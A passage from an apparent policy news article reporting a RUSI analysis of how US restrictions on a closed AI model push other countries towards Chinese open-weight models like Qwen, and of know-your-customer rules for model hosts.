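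The suspension gave businesses outside the United States a reason to prefer such models. RUSI argues that it showed America's allies that Washington could cut off their access to a model overnight, and that this will push more countries towards open-weight models, many of the most popular of which are Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Singapore is building its national AI programme on Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. Download counts don't measure how many products run on a model, and businesses also choose open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. But American providers can't vet developers who have already moved to Qwen for those reasons.

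RUSI accepts that closed models are, for now, the best at reasoning about how to exploit software, so restricting Mythos does deny attackers a capability they can't download. But the gap between closed and downloadable models is narrowing. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on the day CNBC reported that the White House would approve partner lists, matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark.

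Governments could instead require hosting companies to identify their customers, since many small firms rent open-weight models from a host rather than run them on their own machines. A refused customer could still use a host in another country that offers the same model, or buy the hardware. One or two servers with eight chips each can run most open-weight models, far below the threshold of about 760 chips in the American rule on remote access.
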